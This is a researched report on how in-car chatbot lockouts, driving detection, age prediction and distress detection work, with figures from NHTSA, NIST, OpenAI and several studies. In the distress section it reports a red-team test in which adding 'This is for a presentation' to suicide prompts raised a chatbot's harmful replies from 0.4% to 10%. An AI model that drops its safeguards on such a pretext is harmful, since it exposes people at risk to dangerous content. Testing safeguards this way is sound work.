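The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, published guidelines for built-in car screens in 2013. The guidelines are based on experiments that record where people look while they perform a task, such as choosing a song on satellite radio. According to NHTSA (2016), the average glance away from the road should last no more than 2 seconds, and all the glances during the task should total no more than 12 seconds. Under the guidelines, carmakers should lock any task that exceeds either limit while the car is being driven. Sending or receiving a text on a handheld phone takes a driver's eyes off the road for 23 seconds on average, and at 55 mph the car travels more than a third of a mile in that time.

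The evidence is weaker for the 12-second limit on total time looking away than for the other limit. Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, point out that nobody has directly linked total time looking away to crash risk. The carmakers' association had accepted a total of 20 seconds in its 2006 guidelines. A limit on the total also makes more sense for a menu than for a conversation, because a driver who talks for long enough will eventually exceed 12 seconds even if the glances are brief and far apart.

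NHTSA also recommends locking some functions without testing them:

- video unrelated to driving
- certain graphics and photographs
- text that scrolls automatically
- typing for messages, other communication or web browsing
- text for reading, including books, web pages, social media, advertising and messages

This list is partly a judgement. Radio World's *Radio, In-Vehicle CE Guidelines* reported that NHTSA first proposed limiting how many characters a screen could display, then replaced that limit with the recommendation against whole kinds of text. But experiments support keeping both typing and reading on the list. Reagan cites an analysis of 28 experiments in which typing or reading text messages slowed drivers' reactions, made them drift more in their lane and kept their eyes off the road for longer.

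An ordinary chatbot would violate several items in NHTSA's guidelines, since the user types a question and reads an answer that may include pictures. A spoken conversation would not, but only because the guidelines cover looking and touching. NHTSA planned separate guidelines for voice systems, but Monk and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it had still not published any.

NHTSA treats passengers' use of built-in screens and phones differently. For built-in screens, it considers what the driver can see, even if a passenger is operating the screen. Some carmakers therefore give the passenger a separate screen with a privacy filter, or use a camera to check where the driver is looking. For phones, NHTSA proposed in December 2016 that manufacturers make it easy to connect a phone to the car's own screen, and that they add a "driver mode" for phones that are not connected. Driver mode would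 lock the same functions as the car does. Ideally, it would switch on automatically when the phone detected that its user was driving, but not for passengers, bus riders or cyclists. NHTSA thought the technology for telling drivers from passengers still needed work, so it would also have temporarily accepted a mode that drivers switch on themselves.

NHTSA called its 2013 guidelines for cars "nonbinding, voluntary" when it issued them, and Reagan's review, which cites work published in 2026, still describes the guidelines for both cars and phones as voluntary. Reagan's review and the paper by Monk and colleagues both cite the 2016 notice for the phone guidelines, so NHTSA has apparently never issued a final version. The rules that do restrict a chatbot on a car's screen come from the company that controls the software.

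### What CarPlay allows a chatbot to do

Apple opened CarPlay to chatbots in iOS 26.4, and OpenAI announced ChatGPT for CarPlay on 2 April 2026, as Thurrott, a technology news site, reported. Apple requires chatbots to work mainly by voice and not to reply with text or images, but they can still display some simple elements. According to iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini*, these include lists, action buttons and a small map with nearby places marked. AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys* adds that an app can have at most three levels of screens, and that Apple approves each app individually.

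A driver opens ChatGPT in CarPlay by hand, because Apple does not let other companies' chatbots respond to a wake word. MacRumors' *Apple to Allow ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini in CarPlay* reported that these chatbots would also be unable to control the vehicle or the iPhone. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay* confirms that ChatGPT cannot control the car and has no access to maps, vehicle information or live location. The app opens on a list of chats by default. The driver selects "New voice chat" and waits for "Connecting" to change to "Listening" before speaking. A phone setting lets the driver skip the list and start in voice mode.

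These rules match the crash evidence fairly well. They remove typing and reading, and they reduce the need to reach for a phone. An Apple employee told a developer in *Entitlement review and monetization* that apps should not require drivers to handle their iPhone or tell them to pick it up. The weak point is starting the app, which is a small visual and manual task when the driver has to find an icon, tap it and watch for a word to change. This task is avoidable, since Microsoft says a driver can start Copilot in CarPlay by saying "Hey, Siri, ask Copilot".

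The lockout also covers only the car's screen. OpenAI advises drivers to avoid interacting with the phone while the vehicle is moving, but the phone still works, so a driver who wants to read a long answer can pick it up.

In Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), a developer talk about iOS 27, an engineer explains that people can watch videos on the car's screen when they are not driving. If the car signals that video is unavailable, the audio continues without the picture. Losing the picture matters very little for a podcast but more for a football match.

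### The mental load of talking to an assistant

Conversation can distract drivers even when there is no screen to look at. Reagan describes experiments in which drivers talking on the phone kept their eyes on the road but took in less of what they saw, which is called inattention blindness. Across many experiments, phone conversations clearly delayed drivers' reactions but had little or no effect on lane keeping, speed or following distance. A test of a voice assistant therefore needs to measure attention or reactions as well as lane keeping.

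Monk and colleagues tested Gemini Live, Google's conversational voice assistant, on public roads around Bowie, Maryland. They recruited 32 licensed drivers to reach a target sample of 24, balanced by sex and spread over four age groups from 18 to 60. Each driver followed a set route that avoided highways and performed five tasks. The easiest task, used as a baseline, was following directions on the screen. The hardest was a memory test in which drivers checked sums while memorising words. The other three tasks fell between these in difficulty and were a hands-free phone call, a single question to Gemini Live and a longer conversation with it.

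The researchers measured mental load with a small device, fixed to the driver's collarbone, that vibrated every three to five seconds. The driver responded by pressing a switch on one finger, and a press later than 2.5 seconds counted as a miss. Drivers miss more vibrations when another task takes more of their attention.

| Task | Signals missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen |
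|---|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Gemini Live, one question | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Gemini Live, conversation | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Memory test | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

Drivers missed about 50% more signals when they talked to Gemini Live than when they only followed directions. The mental load did not grow during a conversation, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes. Yet the median driver gave both tasks the lowest possible rating for mental effort. Drivers may therefore not notice how much attention a conversation takes, which would make them poor judges of when to stop talking.

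The average glance lengths were all far below 2 seconds. The totals are harder to compare because the tasks differed in length. A single question took about 35 seconds, so drivers spent roughly 16% of that time looking at the screen, compared with about 8% during the longer conversations and 5% or 6% when following directions. This is probably because starting Gemini Live took two taps, and many of the glances in a short exchange would go on opening and closing it. Between glances, drivers asking a single question looked at the road for only 3.9 seconds on average. Monk and colleagues treat 6 seconds as long enough to regain awareness of the traffic, and the average for every other task was above that. ChatGPT in CarPlay also takes two taps by default, so short questions may well have the same problem there.

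Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support the safe use of such assistants in cars. They argue that Gemini Live is about as demanding as a hands-free call, and that large naturalistic studies have not linked hands-free calls to more crashes. But the vibration test is poor at separating moderate loads, as they acknowledge, so similar scores do not establish that the loads are equal. The miss rate for a single question was not significantly lower than the rate for the memory test. Drivers in naturalistic studies also choose when to talk, perhaps waiting for an empty stretch of road, whereas the researchers told drivers in this experiment when to start. Everyday use of Gemini Live could therefore be safer than the experiment suggests, but the low crash risk of phone calls may also depend on drivers' good timing. Google paid for the study, helped to plan it, contributed to the decision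 to submit it for publication and employs two of the five authors.

A simulator experiment by Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025), *ChatGPT on the Road*, produced a more favourable result. It recruited 40 drivers with an average age of 24. Each drove three times for about 15 minutes, once with no assistant, once with an assistant that spoke scripted lines, and once with one based on ChatGPT. On each drive they met four hazards or annoyances, such as a child crossing the road or a car cutting in. They could talk to the ChatGPT assistant at any time by saying "Hey, CARA", but did not have to.

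People drove more steadily with the ChatGPT assistant. Their average lane deviation was 0.21, compared with 0.25 in both other conditions, and their acceleration varied less. But conversation hardly affects lane keeping, and Bond and colleagues did not report how quickly drivers reacted to the hazards, which is where earlier experiments found the harm. They also calculated three statistics for each of seven driving variables, so a few of the 21 comparisons could look significant by chance, although the strongest results would be unlikely to arise that way. The assistant spoke only when called, apart from introducing itself at the start and offering sympathy after each hazard, and drivers could call it without tapping anything. This may have helped, since they could save their questions for quiet moments and keep their hands on the wheel. Of the 251 requests and remarks that the researchers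 sorted by topic, only 63 concerned the drive itself.

Neither experiment measured crashes, and a few dozen drivers would have been too few to do so. Reagan describes the effect of voice recognition on crash risk as unknown. The experiments also don't show what drivers would have done without the assistant. Voice commands lead to shorter glances and more time looking at the road than typing does, so a driver who would otherwise have typed a question is almost certainly safer speaking it, but speaking adds an extra load for a driver who would otherwise have driven in silence. A voice-only design could therefore make each use safer and still increase total distraction if it encouraged many more people to use chatbots while driving.

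It is also uncertain whether a chatbot should show no text at all. *Souffleur* (2026), a paper about a small display for spoken conversations, reviews evidence that brief text lets people check and correct what an assistant has heard. In a driving simulator experiment it cites, people rated a head-up display with only key words as more usable than two displays that showed more. This favors less text over more, but a usability rating cannot establish that a few words are safer than none. Apple's stricter rule is reasonable until someone compares how brief text and no text affect drivers' glances and reactions.

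### Tesla's Passenger Play

Tesla removed a driving lockout from a large fleet and then restored it. Its cars had offered video games on the central screen since 2019, but only in Park. In December 2020, the company introduced Passenger Play, which let people play certain games while the car was moving. NHTSA (2023) describes these as mainly turn-based games with limited motion. The game shrank to make room for the speedometer and controls, and the opening screen had a button for players to confirm that they were passengers.

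A Tesla owner named Vince Patton discovered that drivers too could play video games while the car was moving, and he complained to NHTSA in November 2021. "Somebody's going to get killed," he said, according to Fortune's *Tesla to disable controversial video game feature* (2021). The next month, NHTSA opened an investigation that covered about 580,000 cars. Tesla disabled the feature that same month through a software update, as AP's *U.S. Ends Probe Into Tesla Allowing Video Games While Vehicles are Moving* reported, and 97% of the cars received it within about a month. The update again limited the games to parked cars.

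Tesla said the design created no unreasonable risk. It compared the fairly static game images to a navigation map and said it knew of no collisions linked to Passenger Play. NHTSA's file also lists no crashes. The lack of recorded crashes is weak evidence of safety, because Passenger Play was available for only a year and was used on only a small portion of trips. NHTSA answered that games belong among the functions that should always be locked, and that they could distract the driver even when a passenger was playing. In the Model 3 and Model Y, which made up 86% of the cars, the speed appears only on the screen that displayed the game.

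On about a third of the trips in which someone used Passenger Play while the car was moving, the seat sensor detected nobody in the front passenger seat. Some of these players may have been passengers whom the sensor missed or who leaned forward from the back, but NHTSA took the figure as a sign that drivers were playing. It concluded that many drivers will ignore an on-screen notice and that carmakers need a technical block.

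That finding is directly relevant to other overrides that rely on the user's word, such as telling Meta's glasses "I'm a passenger". It does not give *w*, the share of drivers who evade a lockout, because it covers only trips on which somebody played. Most people driving alone evidently did not play. Tesla could have used the same sensor to keep the games locked unless someone was in the passenger seat. That would have stopped play on the trips NHTSA was worried about, but a driver with a passenger could still have played, and the game would have remained in the driver's view.

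## How accurately products detect driving and estimate age

Tesla's cars could at least check whether anyone was in the front passenger seat. Phones and smart glasses have no seat sensor, so they have to rely on movement and nearby devices to detect whether the user is driving. Age is harder to detect because a chatbot can't observe any change when a person turns eighteen.

### Signals of driving

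The simplest signal of driving is speed, which a phone calculates from GPS. Speed distinguishes people in moving vehicles from people sitting at home, but a bus passenger or a fast cyclist can exceed any threshold low enough to detect a driver in town.

A driver and a passenger in the same car travel at the same speed, so speed gives no evidence of which one is driving. The accuracy of a speed-triggered lockout therefore depends on how many people share a car. If cars carry an average of *n* people and everyone has the lockout, 1/*n* of the people it restricts are drivers. That is 67% with 1.5 people per car and 50% with two. The share is lower when bus and train passengers are included.

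A phone can use Bluetooth to identify the vehicle it is in. If it connects to its owner's car, it is not on a bus, and the owner probably drives that car more often than not. But the connection does not show who is driving on a particular trip, so a product that relies on it will mistake the owner for the driver whenever the owner rides as a passenger.

Motion sensors measure acceleration, which helps a product recognise that a vehicle has started or stopped. Like GPS, they are poor at distinguishing a driver's phone from a passenger's, because both phones slow down with the car. A camera facing the driver can show who is holding the phone, but it belongs to the car, so a chatbot on a phone could use it only if the carmaker shared the result. People may also object to being filmed.

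### The South Australian fleet trial

Ponte, Baldock and Thompson (2016), in *Examination of the effectiveness and acceptability of mobile phone blocking technology*, compared two commercial phone blockers in everyday use. They dropped a third, which read the speed from the car's diagnostics port, because it drained the batteries of some parked cars. In November 2015, 104 employees of an electricity company in South Australia each used one of the two remaining blockers on weekdays for a month.

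Seventy-six of them had only an app, which blocked the phone once GPS had shown a speed above about 20 km/h for at least a minute and released it after the phone had been still for about a minute. The other 28 also had a small windscreen unit, which detected movement with GPS and an accelerometer and triggered the block on the paired phone over Bluetooth. This version used roughly the same speed threshold but released the phone after about 30 seconds. Both products had a passenger button.

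| | App only | App and windscreen unit |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced a block while driving | 70% | 100% |
| Agreed that it worked as it was supposed to | 33% | 79% |
| Agreed that it blocked the phone when it should not have | 43% | 22% |
| Had trouble using the phone after a journey | 59% | 50% |
| Used the passenger button while driving | 13% | 11% |
| Closed the app at least once | 64% | 64% |

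The app on its own often failed to block phones during driving and often blocked them at other times. About 30% of its users never saw a block, and only 20% said it worked every time. Over 40% said it blocked the phone when it should not have, and some complained that it did so on public transport or while they were walking.

The windscreen unit did better, as expected of a trigger tied to one vehicle, though the difference in wrongful blocks could be due to chance. It still blocked some people who were passengers in their own cars. The manufacturer offered a setting meant to block a phone only in the driver's part of the car, but Ponte and colleagues could not get it to work.

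These percentages come from a questionnaire that people filled in after the month was over. Nobody compared the blocks with a record of who was driving, so the percentages are not error rates in the sense defined earlier. Some of the 30% who never saw a block may have disabled the app without meaning to. Of the app-only users who closed it, 55% said they did so by accident and only 6% because they did not want their phone blocked. A quarter of app-only users did not realise that closing the app disabled it. Everyone had an iPhone 5C, which is now an old model, so the trial is better evidence of how the two triggers compare than of error rates on current phones.

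Newer hardware does not remove the trade-off behind these delays. A product that unblocks the phone as soon as the car stops lets the driver text at a red light, but waiting a minute keeps people locked out after they have parked. More than half of the participants were locked out this way at least once, although both products had a button to end the block immediately.

Thirteen of the 104 participants admitted using the passenger button while driving at least once in a month. The evasion rate *w* is a share of drives, so this figure does not measure it. The proportion may also be higher among users of a consumer product, because these participants were volunteers from a company with a strong safety culture and the software logged each press.

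Participants reported making fewer calls and reading fewer texts while driving during the trial. The trial had no comparison group, so the blocker may not have been the cause. Agreement that phone blocking is a good idea fell significantly after participants tried it, though more than 60% in each group would still have recommended their product.

### Three ways to estimate age

A company can estimate age from behaviour and account data or from a photograph of the user's face, or it can read the date of birth on an identity document. Estimating age from behaviour requires no effort from the user, so a company can apply it to every account, but adults and teenagers often raise the same topics, including homework and mortgages. A face is more direct evidence, although people of the same age can look years apart. A document gives the exact date, so the remaining errors come mostly from forged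 or borrowed documents and from people who have none.

OpenAI began applying age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026 and uses face and document checks only for people who want to prove they are adults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The software can overrule an adult date of birth given at sign-up, so a false one is a less reliable workaround than on a site that only asks for a user's age.

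Altman's policy of treating uncertain cases as minors also applies when information is incomplete. This matters for adults with new accounts, who have little history to judge. Someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in provides hardly any of the signals used to estimate age. The same policy would give that person the restricted version, but OpenAI does not explain in either document how it treats logged-out users.

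### Predictions that change

OpenAI updates its age predictions, so an adult who has used the full version for months can lose access to it. The company then emails the user and shows a prompt to verify their age. A restricted account can also be moved to the full version if the software later classifies its owner as an adult.

Repeated predictions give the software more chances to catch a minor it missed, but also more chances to flag an adult. If each prediction had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a particular adult, the chance of at least one wrong flag in 12 predictions would be

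1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

The true figure is probably much closer to 1%, because a person's habits change slowly, so successive predictions will usually agree. Still, an error rate measured at one moment understates how many adults the software will eventually flag. OpenAI limits this by not running age prediction on accounts whose owners have verified their age.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about errors

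OpenAI gives no error rates in its announcement or on its help page. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That corresponds to the 88% sensitivity in the illustration for minors above. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

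OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. Both points may be true, but the reply does not reveal whether the rate has since fallen. OpenAI's two documents also omit several things an outsider would need to judge the system:

- the share of adults it takes for minors
- how its errors vary by age, sex, language or country
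- how probable it must be that a user is a minor before the restrictions apply
- how many wrongly flagged adults regain full access

The first omission is the most serious, because sensitivity means little without the false positive rate. Software that flagged every user as a minor would miss no minors. Among 100 million adult users, each percentage point of false positives puts one million adults in the teen version.

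The 12% is also an average over minors of different ages. Missing mostly 13-year-olds would be more worrying than missing mostly users a few weeks short of 18, who presumably benefit less from a lockout that will soon stop applying to them. A company could report the miss rate separately for each year of age.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that more than a few adult subscribers had been placed in the teen version. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions on topics that interest teenagers could all trigger the error, even for people who had long paid for the most expensive plan. These complaints show that false positives happen, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people who were classified correctly had no reason to post about it.

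### Face estimates near the age of 18

Much better data exist on estimating age from faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs companies' age estimation software on millions of official photographs of people of known age. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the current programme's first results, for six algorithms and about eleven million photographs. NIST has updated the results regularly since.

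The usual measure of age-estimation accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimate and the true age, regardless of direction. On one set of visa photographs, the lowest error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) also cites a NIST figure of 3.08 years.

An average error of three years is large for someone who is 17. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, with the same spread at every age, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 3.9 years. A person of age *a* then passes a threshold *T* with probability Φ((*a* − *T*)/3.9), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

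| True age | Passes if the threshold is 18 | Passes if the threshold is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 0.5% |
| 17½ | 45% | 3% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 90% |

With the threshold at 18, the software lets through nearly half of people aged seventeen and a half. Many shops and websites therefore use a buffer such as Challenge 25, which requires anyone who looks younger than 25 to prove their age in another way. The buffer stops almost all minors, but in this illustration nine out of ten 20-year-olds also have to show a document.

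Real algorithms' errors do not neatly follow a bell curve. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, warns that they can be lopsided and describes the mean absolute error as only a generic indicator. In the 2024 results, for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from immigration offices, Incode's algorithm had an average error of 3.0 years and Neurotechnology's 3.7. Yet in the Challenge 25 test on the same type of photograph, Incode passed 4.7% of minors and Neurotechnology 35.3%, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. The average error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but only overestimates let minors through.

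(NIST calls these passes false positives, because it counts a person as positive when the software judges them old enough. For a lockout aimed at minors they are misses, and they lower its sensitivity.)

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that by May 2026 the lowest rate of wrongly judging people old enough was Dermalog's 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. Errors in the other direction remained more common. An algorithm submitted by Entrust wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young, the lowest and second-lowest such rates so far in the programme.

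Placing people in narrow age bands is even harder. In October 2024, an algorithm from the British company Yoti had the smallest average error for children aged 13 to 16, at 1.88 years. It still placed only 57% of them in that age group, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. A product with different rules for 12-year-olds and 14-year-olds could not rely on a photograph alone.

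### Differences between groups and photographs

Accuracy varies with sex and birthplace, which NIST uses as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Hanaoka reports that, even in good-quality photographs, the average error for people aged 14 to 30 ranged from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Errors were generally larger for women than for men. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a 16-year-old would pass as 18 about 19% of the time with the smaller error and 31% with the larger one. A 20-year-old's chance of being taken for a minor would differ by the same amount.

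The gaps seem to be narrowing. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that in February 2026 a new algorithm from ROC had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission. The May update found that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. But a buyer can't simply choose the top-ranked algorithm, because the rankings change with the weight given to different ages, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

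Accuracy also depends on the photograph. In the 2024 results, Incode's average error for people aged 18 to 24 rose from 3.0 years in immigration-office photographs to 4.5 in photographs from border crossings. NIST's *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card for one algorithm, explains that border officers take these photographs with a webcam and that the head is often at an angle or badly lit. A hurried selfie may be more like a border photograph than an immigration-office one, but a user can retake a selfie, and NIST's test did not include repeat attempts. It also left out disguises and make-up, which a determined teenager might use.

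These rates cannot be applied directly to ChatGPT. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-checking company, for users who want to prove their age. Persona is not among the 16 developers on Hanaoka's 2025 list, though it could be using one of their algorithms. NIST's results also don't cover age prediction from behaviour.

### Counting the override as part of accuracy

The errors that matter to users are those that remain after people have had a chance to correct them. If a share *r* of wrongly flagged people get their access back, the false positive rate falls from *f* to *f*(1 − *r*). If a share *m* of correctly flagged people also get it back, the sensitivity falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *m*).

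The earlier illustration had a million users, of whom the software correctly flagged 88,000 minors and wrongly flagged 45,000 adults. Suppose that 60% of those adults take an age check and 90% of them pass, while 2% of the flagged minors also find a way through. The alternative is a button that says "I'm an adult" and requires no proof, which 95% of the adults and 60% of the minors press. (All of these shares are invented.)

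| | No override | Age check | Button without proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults still restricted | 45,000 | 20,700 | 2,250 |
| Effective false positive rate | 5% | 2.3% | 0.25% |
| Minors still restricted | 88,000 | 86,240 | 35,200 |
| Effective sensitivity | 88% | 86% | 35% |

The age check removes more than half of the wrongful restrictions with little loss of sensitivity. With *B* = 10 and *C* = 1 as before, it averts 841,700 units of harm, compared with 835,000 for no override and about 350,000 for the button. The gain over no override is small because each minor who gets through cancels the benefit of restoring ten adults. It disappears if lost privacy and inconvenience harm each of the 27,000 adults who take the check by more than about a quarter of a unit. The main argument for the check is therefore fairness to wrongly restricted adults, who would otherwise have no remedy.

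The assumed pass rate of 90% may be too high, because adults whom the behavioural software mistakes for minors are probably younger than average, and face checks are least reliable for people just over 18. In the bell-curve illustration, a face check with a threshold of 18 wrongly fails a 20-year-old three times in ten. Adults who have an identity document could avoid this error by using it instead. For accounts to which OpenAI does not offer the check, *r* is zero unless the prediction changes.

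Whether a restriction appears at all when the software should flag someone is a separate matter, which audits with test accounts can examine.

### The privacy cost of proving one's age

An adult who wants to leave ChatGPT's teen version opens the account settings and follows a link to Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. The document must show the person's name, date of birth and photograph, but the person may cover the document number. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them.

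OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction. During the rollout, however, TechRadar reported, citing OpenAI's help site, that Persona passed back only a yes or a no. A yes would be enough to lift the restriction, so it is reasonable to ask why OpenAI needs the date. OpenAI may need the date to move verified 17-year-olds to the adult version when they turn 18, which its help page says it does.

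Many users object to providing any proof of age. One Reddit user, quoted by TechRadar, threatened to stop paying and close the account if OpenAI requested a selfie. Others suspected that the company was preparing to demand identification from everyone, or feared that it would train models on their images. OpenAI says that the check exists only to correct mistakes and that people who decline it can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. That choice limits the harm to adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers, but those who decline the check are still worse off than they were before the mistake.

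Other critics think the system is too lenient with minors. In Fortune (2025), the lawyer Jenny Kim questioned how OpenAI would keep children away from adult material, and the company pointed to age prediction and its cautious default. OpenAI's own council on wellbeing warned that minors would almost certainly find ways to get access, according to Engadget. Engadget's *OpenAI is launching age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* predicted something similar, citing the games platform Roblox's experience. Requiring a document from every user would probably address these concerns better than a more cautious default, but it would reduce privacy for all adults instead of only those the software flags.

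More personal data can also make facial age estimates more accurate. When NIST gave Idemia's algorithm an earlier photograph of the same person, labeled with their age at the time, its average error fell from 3.02 to 1.99 years. A company could use this method only by obtaining and keeping a dated photograph of each user, which would conflict with a promise to delete selfies after a week.

A passenger button is much less intrusive than OpenAI's age check, because users only have to say that they are passengers on the current trip and do not have to reveal a name, face or date of birth. However, a passenger has to press the button on every trip, while an adult needs to pass OpenAI's check only once.

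The fleet trial shows that even a passenger button can reduce privacy. Both phone blockers reported phone use to a web portal, and the app-only product recorded each use of passenger mode there. An employer or parent could read these reports and could also disable the passenger button. Logging may discourage drivers from lying without requiring proof from honest passengers, but it reveals to someone else when those passengers were travelling. It would probably deter very few users of a consumer chatbot if no employer or parent could read the log.

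## How products detect emotional distress and what they then change

Products have to infer distress from what a user writes, because distress leaves no official record and can come and go within an hour. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can prove their age with a document, but a user whom it mistakes for someone in crisis can usually contest the inference only by writing something else.

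### What the software reads

The clearest evidence of distress is a direct statement, such as a user writing that they want to die. Other evidence depends on context. Asking how to find a new home for a dog is ordinary by itself, but it may be a warning sign from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they would not be around much longer. A detector that reads each message separately would miss the connection.

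*Beyond Simulations* describes how Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, combines several detectors. A fast model converts the user's text into numbers that represent its meaning and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. A slower language model then checks the flagged text to weed out false alarms. If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app displays a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more strictly for up to five turns. Ash's conversational model can also recommend a helpline based on its own judgement, whether or not the banner appears.

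This overlap helps detect distress that is expressed indirectly. One user explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours stood for the level of risk. The separate detector did not flag later messages written only in the code, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources.

ChatGPT can now also use evidence from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes in rare, high-risk situations. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error in a note can affect later conversations.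 If a note wrongly attributed a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist, ChatGPT might treat the novelist's later questions with unnecessary caution. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between everyday replies with and without the notes, so the notes seem to have little downside for most people.

### Why the label is hard to check

A camera can show who is driving, and a birth certificate can show how old someone is. Distress has no comparable record, so researchers usually test a detector by having clinicians read the conversation and treating the clinicians' judgement as the truth. This measures how well the software agrees with expert readers. If a user hides a suicide plan, the clinicians and the software may both call the conversation safe, and the test will count a missed case as a correct result.

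Clinicians agree quite well on whether a conversation contains suicidal or self-harm content. In the audit of Ash, reviewers gave the same label to 332 of 343 sessions. Clinicians agree less on how serious the risk is and how a chatbot should respond. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and language models playing users with a set level of risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, and all three agreed on 75% of the ratings. In the most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm".

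The clinicians also judged how suicidal each simulated user was, and 72% of these judgements matched the level the researchers had set. Nearly all the mismatches were off by one level, and in nine out of ten mismatches the clinician saw less risk than the researchers intended. The language models playing the users may have failed to convey the risk, so the clinicians may not have been at fault.

Fiction and research make distress harder to detect, because a novelist's suicide scene or a student's question about methods can use the same words as a person in crisis. A stated purpose does not settle the matter, since a teacher may give it honestly and someone at risk may give it to get around a restriction. *Beyond Simulations* reports a test that added "This is for a presentation" to the end of ten prompts about suicide and self-harm. Harmful replies from Ash's conversational model, tested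 without the app's other safeguards, rose from 0.4% to 10%.

A chatbot can resolve some of the doubt by asking the user directly about suicidal thoughts or safety. General-purpose chatbots often failed to ask in simulations that Bentley and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3. A language model graded the conversations and marked half of them as containing a harmful failure to ask. But asking helps only if the user answers truthfully, so it depends on whether people expect to be worse off for answering honestly.

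### How accurate the detectors are

Most of the published error rates come from companies testing their own products. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tests a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages labelled by clinicians. The filter caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the others. A general-purpose safety filter from NVIDIA was much less consistent, catching between 50% and 100% depending on the kind of crisis. If Verily's rates held for ChatGPT users, about 16% of flags for suicidal planning or intent would be correct, because few users express either. Real messages may also be harder to classify than simulated ones.

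The audit of Ash used real conversations. Slingshot uses a language model to audit conversations afterwards, and clinicians who could not see the model's output read the same 600 randomly chosen sessions. The model raised 11 flags, of which 6 were correct. It caught all six true cases and had a false positive rate of 0.8%. Six cases are too few to establish the model's sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

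The detector that controls Ash's banner did less well. The researchers sampled 10,000 sessions each from September and December 2025. Among the sessions that the auditing model flagged, the banner's detector caught 300 in September and 156 in December, but it missed 45 and 35 that clinicians confirmed. Even if every session it caught was a true case, its sensitivity among these sessions was at most 87% in September and 82% in December. Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions, so only three had neither the banner nor those resources. Four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot, and the study covers only users who agreed to share their data for research.

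A model that detects a crisis may still reply badly. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) assembled more than 2,000 user inputs from 12 public datasets and tested how well three language models sorted them into six crisis categories. It also assessed models' responses and found that a non-negligible share were inappropriate or harmful, especially those about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

Bentley and colleagues used a scoring guide in which missing a suicidal user has high potential for harm, while flagging a user who is not at risk has low potential. That ranking suits a product that responds mildly to flags, but not one that ends the conversation.

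### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of three problems and how well its updated GPT-5 model responds.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
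| Automated score, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated score, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

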